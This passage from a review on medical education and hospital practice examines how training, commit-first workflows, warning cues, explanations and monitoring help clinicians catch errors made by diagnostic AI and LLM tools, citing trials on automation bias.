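| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practising on faults that the aid missed greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid failed to flag a fault, but it did not reduce commission errors, in which students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

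Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. More thorough checking does not guarantee that people will catch more wrong diagnoses.

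Together, the experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A radiology resident who practises only on false marks may therefore still miss cancers that the software does not mark. Practice with seeded errors should include both wrong suggestions and missing flags, as well as many correct outputs so that she doesn't learn to reject whatever the tool proposes. Neither experiment tested whether training made people override correct advice.

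These results also qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. The right training seems to reduce omission errors, at least for an hour or two. However, all the students had practised finding faults by hand before they used the aid, and three-quarters still followed its wrong diagnosis. A few hours of practice is much less preparation than a medical degree, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who can diagnose unaided will catch a tool's mistakes.

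Warnings did little for the students who never saw the aid fail in training. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial with medical students, in which the disclaimer did not have the intended effect.

By the second unreported fault, the students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others, presumably because they had by then seen the aid fail. One failure may be enough to change people's behaviour. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. Seeded errors could teach radiologists from experience that AI can fail, which ordinary work seldom does.

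A medical version might look like the exercise proposed in *From authoring to editing*. After a simulated consultation, trainees review the note an AI scribe has drafted and correct its factual errors, omissions and inventions. To catch these, trainees mostly need to remember what the patient said. To practise catching wrong diagnoses, they would need cases in which the tool's answer is medically wrong. Writing those cases would be slow, but a hospital could reuse them with each new group of residents.

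### Classroom exercises with chatbots

Medical schools have begun to let students practise on real chatbot answers, including any mistakes they contain. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 185 second-year students who had not yet started clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

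Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most, which complicates the argument for staged access, because staged access would keep those students from using the tool. But they also had the most room to improve, and students who do badly on a first attempt tend to do better on a second anyway. The pilot tested whether the chatbot helped with one case, not whether students learned anything they could use without it.

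Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because those who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who changed her ranking for the worse was right to report that the AI had influenced her. Stronger evidence is that 26 students ended up with a less accurate ranking, which they presumably would not have submitted if they had recognised the mistake.

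The pilot did not compare these students with others who had missed the lecture, so the lecture may have prevented many more bad changes or none.

*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* (Worden, Cruise and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise for 155 first-year students at the University of Virginia. Each student had two weeks to write a 300- to 500-word critique of one ChatGPT answer about a patient with a suspected genetic disease, and had to cite four or five sources. The students then met in groups of nine with a genetic counsellor for 90 minutes, which took about 26 hours of counsellors' time in total.

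This exercise trains students to check an answer against the medical literature. The students argued that ChatGPT's answers were useful summaries for laypeople but lacked details that matter for diagnosis and treatment. The exercise gives less practice in noticing a conflict, because its instructions told students to look for faults, and a doctor on a ward gets no such instruction.

Worden and colleagues report mostly positive student comments on the exercise, though some students found the discussion superficial or the essay unnecessary. They do not report how many of ChatGPT's errors the students found, or how many correct statements the students wrongly criticised. The teachers did not hand out correct answers, so a student who criticised a correct statement might not have learned of the mistake until a later course covered the disease, if at all.

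A school could measure error detection with little extra work. If geneticists marked every error in the ten ChatGPT answers beforehand, teachers could count how many each student found and how many correct statements the student mistook for errors. Having students check a new answer some months later would give the school some evidence of whether they had kept the skill, but it would need a comparison group to show that the exercise was responsible.

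### Supervising a resident who has used an LLM

Supervisors can also teach error detection on the ward. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposes a method called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. The review cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

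Suppose a resident sees a 32-year-old woman who has been vomiting for two days and feels faint. She has lost six kilograms in three months. Her blood sodium is low, her potassium is high and her kidney function is nearly normal. The resident consults an LLM and tells his supervisor that the patient has gastroenteritis and needs fluids.

1. Diagnosis. The supervisor asks the resident to think out loud, both about the patient and about how he used the LLM. He admits that he had no diagnosis in mind beforehand. He had typed in the vomiting, the faintness and the low sodium, and left out the weight loss and the potassium.
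2. Evidence. She asks what supports gastroenteritis and what does not. The vomiting fits, but a two-day infection does not explain three months of weight loss. Vomiting also tends to lower potassium, and hers is high. The supervisor then asks how he checked the LLM's answer, and he says that it sounded right.
3. Feedback. She asks him to judge his own work before she comments. He took a thorough history, but he gave the LLM only part of it and stopped thinking when the answer seemed to fit.
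4. Teaching. She explains that the adrenal glands make aldosterone, a hormone that causes the kidneys to keep sodium and get rid of potassium. If the glands fail, sodium falls and potassium rises. She adds that an LLM cannot take account of a result that nobody has given it.
5. Recommendation on AI use. He may go on using the LLM, but for now he should write down his own list of diagnoses first and show her both.

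Adrenal failure can kill quickly, so in practice the supervisor should treat the patient before finishing this conversation. She would take blood to measure cortisol, another adrenal hormone, and give a replacement steroid straight away. The full discussion may have to wait until the afternoon.

The method covers most of the steps in catching an error and is the only design here that routinely combines medical teaching with teaching about AI. It also works when the resident has accepted the tool's answer without doubt, as this one did. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes an alternative called SEED (surface, explore, evaluate, decide) for cases where the learner's answer conflicts with the AI's, but this resident had no opinion of his own.

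DEFT-AI has spread quickly. The University of British Columbia tells students in its rules to use it, UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents it to teachers, and a handout from AAAAI (2026), the American society for allergy specialists, recommends it for supervising fellows. This shows that teachers find it appealing. To find out whether it works, researchers would have to compare residents whose supervisors use it with residents under ordinary supervision, and test both groups on new cases.

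It also depends on the supervisor. If she had accepted the diagnosis of gastroenteritis too, the conversation might have strengthened the resident's confidence in a wrong answer. In teaching slides in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, Chang and Day (2025) acknowledge that a supervisor may be uncomfortable with AI and worry that it knows more than she does. They advise her to learn alongside the trainee. That seems reasonable for learning about AI, but the supervisor in this example could help only because she already knew what aldosterone does. These discussions also take time. If each took ten minutes, six a day would take a supervisor an extra hour.

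### Courses about AI

AI-literacy courses are easier to schedule than one-to-one supervision. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop that teaches residents to write a structured prompt, verify the answer against outside sources and decide how much scrutiny it needs given the risk to the patient. The workshop could help residents catch errors such as nonexistent citations, which they would find by looking up each one, but it won't help them notice that a high potassium level is odd in someone who has been vomiting.

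Studies of these courses often measure outcomes, such as awareness of AI tools, that don't show whether students can tell when a tool is wrong. *Medical students’ knowledge and attitude towards using artificial intelligence in medical education* reports that the share of students who had heard of chatbots for student support rose from 57.7% before the teaching to 86.2% after it.

Courses could have mixed effects on error detection. In an earlier survey at the University of Florida, Xu and colleagues found that students who had encountered AI in medical school were more likely to cross-check chatbots, which should help them catch errors. But they were also more likely to trust AI with clinical decisions, which could make them miss more. The students reported their own behaviour, and those who already liked AI may have sought out the teaching.

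*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested whether access to an LLM improved diagnosis among 60 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had trained in AI, including the use of LLMs, so the trial did not measure the effect of training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to diagnose up to six written cases with either an LLM and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time.

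The abstract concludes that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". But both groups had the same AI training, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of having the LLM. Untrained physicians might have gained as much from it. To isolate the effect of training, the study would have needed to assign training at random and give the LLM to both trained and untrained physicians.

The American trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians gained only about two points from GPT-4, is a poor substitute for the missing comparison. Those physicians scored 74% without an LLM, compared with 42.6% in Pakistan, so they had much less room to improve. The doctors, the cases and possibly the LLMs also differed.

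In the Pakistani trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even after the course, physicians did not get the full benefit of its answers. The trial compared scores with and without the LLM, so its results don't show how often physicians caught the LLM's mistakes. The later trial that did insert errors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had no untrained group either.

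### A trial of mechanism teaching and seeded-error practice

Researchers could test the two most promising designs together by randomly assigning residents to receive one, the other, both or neither. Each kind of training would last four hours. Residents would spend four hours on something unrelated for each kind they did not receive, so that no group did better just because it had more teaching or attention.

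| Group | First four hours | Second four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Communication skills | Research methods |
| Mechanisms only | Disease mechanisms | Research methods |
| Seeded errors only | Communication skills | Practice on seeded errors |
| Both | Disease mechanisms | Practice on seeded errors |

In the mechanism sessions, residents would explain the findings in a series of cases without any tool. In the seeded-error sessions, they would diagnose cases with an LLM whose advice was sometimes wrong or incomplete, then learn which errors they had missed and which correct answers they had rejected.

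Six months later, every resident would diagnose 40 new cases. The LLM would give correct advice on 24, wrong advice on 8 and no advice on 8, and the researchers would rotate the cases so each appeared in all three conditions. They should present the test as an ordinary diagnostic exercise, because residents who remember the seeded errors might otherwise search for them much harder than they would at work. Even so, catch rates would probably be higher than in daily use, as in other seeded-error experiments.

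The wrong-override rate would largely determine how many residents the trial would need. If answers from the same resident are modestly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the trial would need about 75 residents for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 55%. It would need about 160 for the same chance of detecting a rise in the wrong-override rate from 2% to 5%.

Settling for 75 would be a mistake. With a tool that is 90% accurate, a programme that produced both of those changes would lower final accuracy from 92.2% to 91.0%. A small trial could easily detect the extra errors that residents caught but miss the correct answers they changed to wrong ones, and its results could lead to a recommendation for training that made patients worse off.

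If the mechanism group caught more errors without changing more correct answers to wrong ones, that would be the first direct evidence that learning how diseases work helps doctors oversee AI. If mechanism teaching helped only residents who had also practised on seeded errors, that would suggest they need practice to apply their knowledge to a tool's answers. Testing for this combined effect would require roughly four times as many residents as testing for a separate effect of the same size, so several hospitals would have to take part.

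Every resident in the trial would already have studied physiology for years, so if four more hours made no difference, medical schools could not conclude that those years were unnecessary.

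## Workflow, warnings and explanations at the point of decision

Besides training its doctors, a hospital can change how they see a diagnostic tool's answer when they make a decision. It can hide the answer until the doctor has written her own, put a warning beside it, or have the software give reasons for it. Unlike training, these measures don't teach her anything new, but they may determine whether she uses what she already knows.

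### Committing before seeing the advice

In a commit-first workflow, the clinician records her own diagnosis before seeing the tool's. The doctor in the chest-pain example would have to list possible causes before "heart attack" appeared on the screen.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

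The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, because there it is clearest whether the AI was right.

| Accuracy of final answers | Saw the AI at once | Committed first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's resisted more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told the AI's errors from its correct answers, was about 2.0, compared with 2.1 for those who saw the AI's answer at once. Committing first apparently made radiologists more willing to override the AI without making them better at telling when it was wrong. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

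Those who committed to an answer first also rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Revising more would have improved their accuracy, because the AI alone was right on 94% of all findings and they were right on 90%.

Doctors are sometimes more willing to change their initial answers. In the Swedish study of ear disease, participants switched to the right diagnosis about half the time when correct advice contradicted them. The Mars radiologists had to reopen a long checklist they had just finished, which may have discouraged them from changing their answers.

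### From Tool to Teammate

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders for written diagnosis. They analysed results from 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, who had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

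In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the commit-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then revised or kept what they had written. The groups differ in size because the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Commit-first group's initial answers, without AI | 75% |
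| Commit-first group's final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group's final answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI helped in either order. The group that saw it first scored 3 points higher, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary results.

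No group worked without AI throughout. Physicians who knew they could revise their initial answers may have put less effort into them, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same vignettes, to their tailored instructions. That seems too confident, because they did not compare the tailored GPT-4 with ordinary GPT-4. Also, only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

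The researchers suspect that physicians who see the AI's answer first anchor on it. Their results are compatible with this, since a group that followed a good AI more closely would score higher. But the researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial cannot show how much the same willingness to follow the AI would lower scores when it is wrong. Among physicians who gave their own answer first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

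There is better evidence that the AI anchored on the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the physician's answers and 3% when it had not. The corresponding figures for recommended next steps were 52% and 24%. This happened even though the AI's instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's input.

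An LLM that is given a doctor's diagnosis may repeat her mistake. This could undo much of the benefit of having her commit to a diagnosis first, because no disagreement would alert her to the error. A hospital could avoid this by generating the LLM's opinion from the case alone and hiding it until she has committed.

### What commit-first preserves and what it costs

Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's gives the doctor something to compare it with, which she needs to notice a conflict. It also makes her practise recalling and weighing possible causes, as in the classroom version of the exercise, and leaves a record of whether she or the tool was right. Sánchez includes forming hypotheses first in his description of calibrated reliance, but as a proposal rather than a method that trials have shown to work.

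Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice does not stop them from abandoning a correct one afterwards. The dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers for an LLM's wrong ones had all committed to their answers first. A doctor can also satisfy the requirement by typing the first thing that comes to mind.

Committing first may add little time. The Mars radiologists took about three minutes per image in either order. Everett's commit-first physicians averaged 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor making 20 diagnoses a day, that would add 19 to 31 minutes.

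Advice may also arrive too late to help. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 English general practitioners diagnose nine simulated patients by asking for information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. Another group gave a diagnosis and then saw the possibilities they had not yet ruled out.

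Accuracy was 63% with no list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was clearly better than none, but the early and late results are close enough that timing may not explain the difference between them. The full list always included the right diagnosis, so the experiment did not test what happens when a tool is wrong.

Timing may still matter, because a doctor who has settled on bronchitis may not ask the question that would have suggested asthma, and a list shown afterwards cannot supply the missing answer. The early list was also unranked, so it gave doctors more diagnoses to consider without recommending one. A hospital might reasonably show such a list at the start of a consultation and withhold the tool's preferred diagnosis until the doctor has recorded her own.

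### A traffic light beside the answer

Another approach is to show a warning with the advice rather than change when the advice arrives. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from the Pakistani team behind the earlier seeded-error trial, tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors.

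Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating and traffic light by averaging ratings from three LLMs. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain for something a hospital could add to a screen, though the interval also includes very small gains. The score covers all six vignettes, so if the cues made no difference on the three with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. The abstract does not report the two sets separately, so the cues may also have led physicians to reject correct advice.

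The trial tested the cues together, although they probably work differently. Knowing that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time might make a doctor more or less suspicious in general, but it doesn't help her identify which answers are wrong. The traffic light could help with that because it changes from case to case.

According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rate advice that GPT-5.1 had itself produced. They planned to show red when the average rating was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange when it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

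This probably mattered little in the trial, because GPT-5.1 was rating errors that the researchers had planted in the answers, not its own mistakes. In a hospital, it would be rating diagnoses it had reached from the same notes, and might well rate its own mistakes highly.

The other two raters would help only when they did not make the same mistake. If the chest-pain patient's notes gave the blood pressure in only one arm, all three LLMs could easily agree on a heart attack, and the light would not turn red.

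A light that misses errors the models share could be worse than no light. Suppose doctors catch 40% of an LLM's errors without a light, 70% when the light is red, and only 20% when it is orange or green, because the other models' apparent agreement reassures them. If the light turns red for 90% of errors, doctors catch 65% overall. If it turns red for only 25% of errors, they catch 32.5%. With these invented rates, the light has to turn red for more than 40% of errors to be better than no light.

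It is also unclear whether the physicians in the trial were detecting errors or following a second tool. A doctor who sees a red light might return to the notes and find that the diagnosis does not explain the blood pressures, or she might reject the advice because of the light alone. Researchers could distinguish these responses by sometimes showing a red light beside correct advice. Doctors who checked the notes would usually keep the advice, while those who followed the light would reject it.

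Following a reliable light may be good enough for the patient. But if the doctor does nothing else, her oversight would add nothing, because the hospital could have the software withhold any recommendation with a red light. Her knowledge matters more in the next step, because a red light indicates that a heart attack is doubtful but does not identify other possible diagnoses, such as a torn aorta.

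### Heatmaps

Regulators and developers have long hoped that explanations would expose a tool's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a large early test of this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

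The clinicians assessed two vignettes without AI, then three with a standard AI model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% the clinicians achieved without AI.

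| Advice | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased advice clearly caused harm, and heatmaps did not reliably reduce it. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

Surprisingly, the explanations did not help more. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Any clinician knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so they probably did not miss the problem because they lacked knowledge of anatomy. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. A doctor might see colour over the ribs and assume that the model had found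 something in the lung behind them.

Later evidence on heatmaps is also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the areas it was based on. The second increase could be due to chance. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the heatmaps helped surgeons on the scans that the AI got wrong.

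### Confidence scores

Clinicians could use a confidence score to decide which answers to check, but how the software displays the score may matter more than the number. In the Mars study, radiologists could see the AI's score for every finding, and a red triangle marked scores of 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 20% of findings that scored just below the cut-off (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%).

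A difference of a few points in the confidence score can hardly justify that jump. The radiologists seem to have responded more to the triangle than to the score. The jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among those who had committed to a judgement first, which is one of the better arguments for that workflow. A traffic-light display may have the same weakness, because it also reduces a gradual scale to a few categories.

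### Written reasons

Written reasons seem easier to check than a heatmap, since a doctor can compare each step with what she knows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief comments, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

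| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the top answer | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

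Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct an LLM's errors. The table does not support that very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a bare answer. Those given step-by-step reasons did better at least partly because they followed correct advice more often. GPT-4 also gave more correct advice in this format.

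Step-by-step reasons kept their advantage after one statistical adjustment for GPT-4's varying accuracy, but not in a comparison of only the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not always the same across formats.

The list of five did worst, perhaps because a radiologist could weigh all five diagnoses carefully and feel that she had considered everything, even when the right one was missing. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and others in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4's list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by four alternatives, and left melanoma out. The English doctors' longer list may have helped because it always included the right answer and did not single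 out one diagnosis as the most likely.

Like the earlier experiment with medical students, these results suggest that reasons mainly make advice more persuasive.

### Prompts to stop and think

Some software is designed to make people reason before they accept an answer, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. It may show advice only on request, or make the user wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs with laypeople. Fogliato and colleagues summarize the research as showing that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it, and that cognitive forcing improved performance but took extra time.

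A hospital could use a more medical prompt, such as "Which finding does this diagnosis not explain?" In the low-sodium example, that question would expose the tool's mistake, but only to a doctor who knows what SIADH should look like. A prompt can lead a doctor to use what she already knows, but it can't fill gaps in her knowledge, which Sánchez reports contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do.

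Prompts may also become less effective with repetition. A doctor who must answer the same question 40 times a day, for a tool that is nearly always right, will probably start typing "none". The Mars radiologists who committed first found the AI less useful than the others did, so staff may resist a workflow even if it catches more errors. It would make sense to ask the question only when a mistake could kill or independent models disagree, though this would again miss errors that the models share.

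All of these measures need time to work. The physicians in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, and the warning-signal trial allowed about 75 minutes for six cases. Neither trial varied the time available, so neither can show how much of the benefit would remain in a crowded emergency department. A doctor with two minutes may see the red light and know which test would settle the question, but have no time to order it.

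### Compared with training

The table shows two of these measures alongside the two training experiments with the clearest results. The studies used different tasks and scales, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

| Measure | Result | When researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cue and traffic light | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher | With the cues on screen |
| Heatmap beside biased advice | Accuracy 2.3 points higher (could be chance) | With the heatmap on screen |
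| Two hours comparing similar diseases | Score 16 points higher after a misleading case | A week later |
| An hour's practice with an aid that missed faults | 18% missed the first unreported fault, compared with 80% | In the test that followed |

Training looks at least as strong, but the Brazilian residents who compared similar diseases faced a misleading earlier case rather than a tool, and the people who practised with the faulty aid were engineering students. None of the four experiments compared training with a change to the screen. Both groups in the warning-signal trial had taken AI training, so the cues added 7.6 points beyond any effect of the training. Untrained physicians might gain more from a warning because they are less wary, or less because they do not know how to respond.

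Doctors can forget what they learned in a two-hour training session, whereas a traffic-light warning appears with every case. But the trial measured the light's effect in a single session, when it was new. After a year, doctors might ignore it, or trust it so much that they stop checking cases that aren't marked red. To find out, researchers would have to test doctors after months of use, include some errors that the light misses, and test them again with it switched off.

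## Assessment, hospital monitoring and legal duties

Few hospitals are likely to test their doctors in this way unless somebody requires it. Medical schools, licensing bodies, residency accreditors, hospitals and regulators share responsibility for a doctor's competence, and each could assume that another has checked whether she can catch a tool's errors.

### Three ways to test a doctor

An examiner could test a doctor without diagnostic AI, with a working AI tool, or with an AI tool whose output contains deliberate errors. A doctor who cannot oversee such a tool might still pass any of these tests.

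| Test | What it measures | Who could pass and still be a poor overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without a tool | Her own knowledge and reasoning | A doctor who diagnoses well alone but gives way to a tool |
| Diagnosis with a working tool | How often she and the tool reach the right answer together | A doctor who accepts every output |
| Diagnosis with seeded errors | Which wrong outputs she corrects | A doctor who rejects most outputs, if the examiner counts only caught errors |

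The test with a working tool is the most realistic, but it may reveal very little about the doctor. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a doctor who copies its answers will score about 90%.

Tests that seed errors among the AI's outputs come closest to measuring how well a doctor oversees it, but a reliable one would be long. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 39% to 78%. The examiner would also need perhaps 100 correct outputs to measure how often she wrongly overrides the tool. At three minutes each, these 120 cases would take six hours.

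The pass mark would also depend on the tool. The formula for final accuracy implies that a doctor whose corrections raise accuracy with a 90% accurate tool may lower it with a 98% accurate one. A medical licence therefore cannot certify that a doctor is competent to oversee AI in general. Her hospital would have to test her with the tools it uses, and ideally retest her after a major update.

### What schools and accreditors require

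Candidates take the United States Medical Licensing Examination without AI tools, so it tests their unaided knowledge. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits American schools that award the MD, requires them to teach critical judgement based on evidence. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education requires residency programmes to assess patient care, medical knowledge and learning from one's own practice, among other competencies. A programme could reasonably treat catching AI errors as part of any of these competencies, but it could assess them all without showing residents an incorrect AI output.

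Professional associations have given more specific advice about AI. Garvey (2025), in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) had recently adopted a policy to expand AI training at every stage of medical education. The AMA co-sponsors the LCME with the Association of American Medical Colleges, but its policy does not change the LCME's standards. Garvey says residency programmes are still working out how to teach AI literacy, although 66% of physicians in an AMA survey used some kind of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier.

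Kimberly Lomis, who works on medical education at the AMA, told Garvey that many residents are like people who have learned to operate a car but not the rules of the road. The comparison is apt, and it also suggests that residents should be tested as well as taught, since learner drivers take a test because lessons alone would not show who was fit to drive.

Some schools do have binding rules. The University of British Columbia restricts when its students may use AI, but students can follow these rules without showing that they can catch a tool's mistakes.

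### Errors that no single clinician can see

Even an excellent overseer would miss faults that appear only across many patients. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes in the test described earlier. Sánchez reports an area under the curve of 0.63, which means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results were published in 2021, so they describe an old version of the model.

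About 7% of the hospital stays in that test involved sepsis. A doctor who looked after 30 patients like these a month would see about two with sepsis, and the model would miss one or two of them. She would need about 85 sepsis cases, or more than three years of work, to estimate the model's detection rate to within ten percentage points. She would discover much sooner that most alerts were false, because she would have to respond to them.

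Obermeyer and colleagues found a different hidden fault in 2019, in software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

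A doctor might have noticed that one Black patient was sicker than his score suggested, but she could easily have attributed this to ordinary inaccuracy. To find the bias, researchers had to compare the health of many Black and white patients with the same score. This software did not make diagnoses, but a diagnostic tool trained on biased records could fail in the same way.

Sánchez also warns that changes in patients or diseases can make a tool less accurate without anyone noticing. The same scan would still produce the same output, so a doctor would have no obvious sign of a problem.

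### What a hospital can monitor

Hospitals can look for these faults by combining records from all their doctors. Before switching on a new tool's alerts, a hospital could run it silently for some months and compare its output with what happened to the patients. Such a trial would probably have exposed the sepsis model's weakness before any doctor relied on it.

The override rate is the easiest thing to count once the tool is in use, but it is hard to interpret. The invented clinician from earlier, who catches 40% of the errors of a 90% accurate tool and overrides 2% of its correct outputs, overrides 58 of every 1,000 outputs and corrects 40 errors. A colleague who overrode 58 outputs at random would have the same override rate but would correct at most six errors on average. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it.

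The hospital can distinguish these possibilities by following up cases where the doctor and the tool disagreed. A biopsy, a later scan or the patient's recovery will often show who was right. But this would miss the errors that the doctor accepted. The hospital should therefore also have a reviewer who can't see the tool's answer check a random sample of cases where the doctor and the tool agreed. For the invented clinician, a sample of 200 would contain about 13 errors. With a 98% accurate tool, it would contain only two or three, so the hospital would need a much larger sample.

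Checking performance for each group of patients takes many cases too. Suppose a tool detects 24 of 30 cancers in women from one ethnic minority. Its true detection rate in that group could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. A small hospital might take years to see 30 such cancers, so hospitals that use the same tool would do better to pool their results.

Sánchez concludes that hospitals should measure clinicians' performance both with and without AI. To measure it without AI, a department could run regular audits in which doctors diagnose stored cases with the tool off. Each audit would need about 290 diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Fifteen doctors reading 20 cases each could practically supply these, but 20 cases are far too few to judge an individual doctor.

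### The European Union's AI Act

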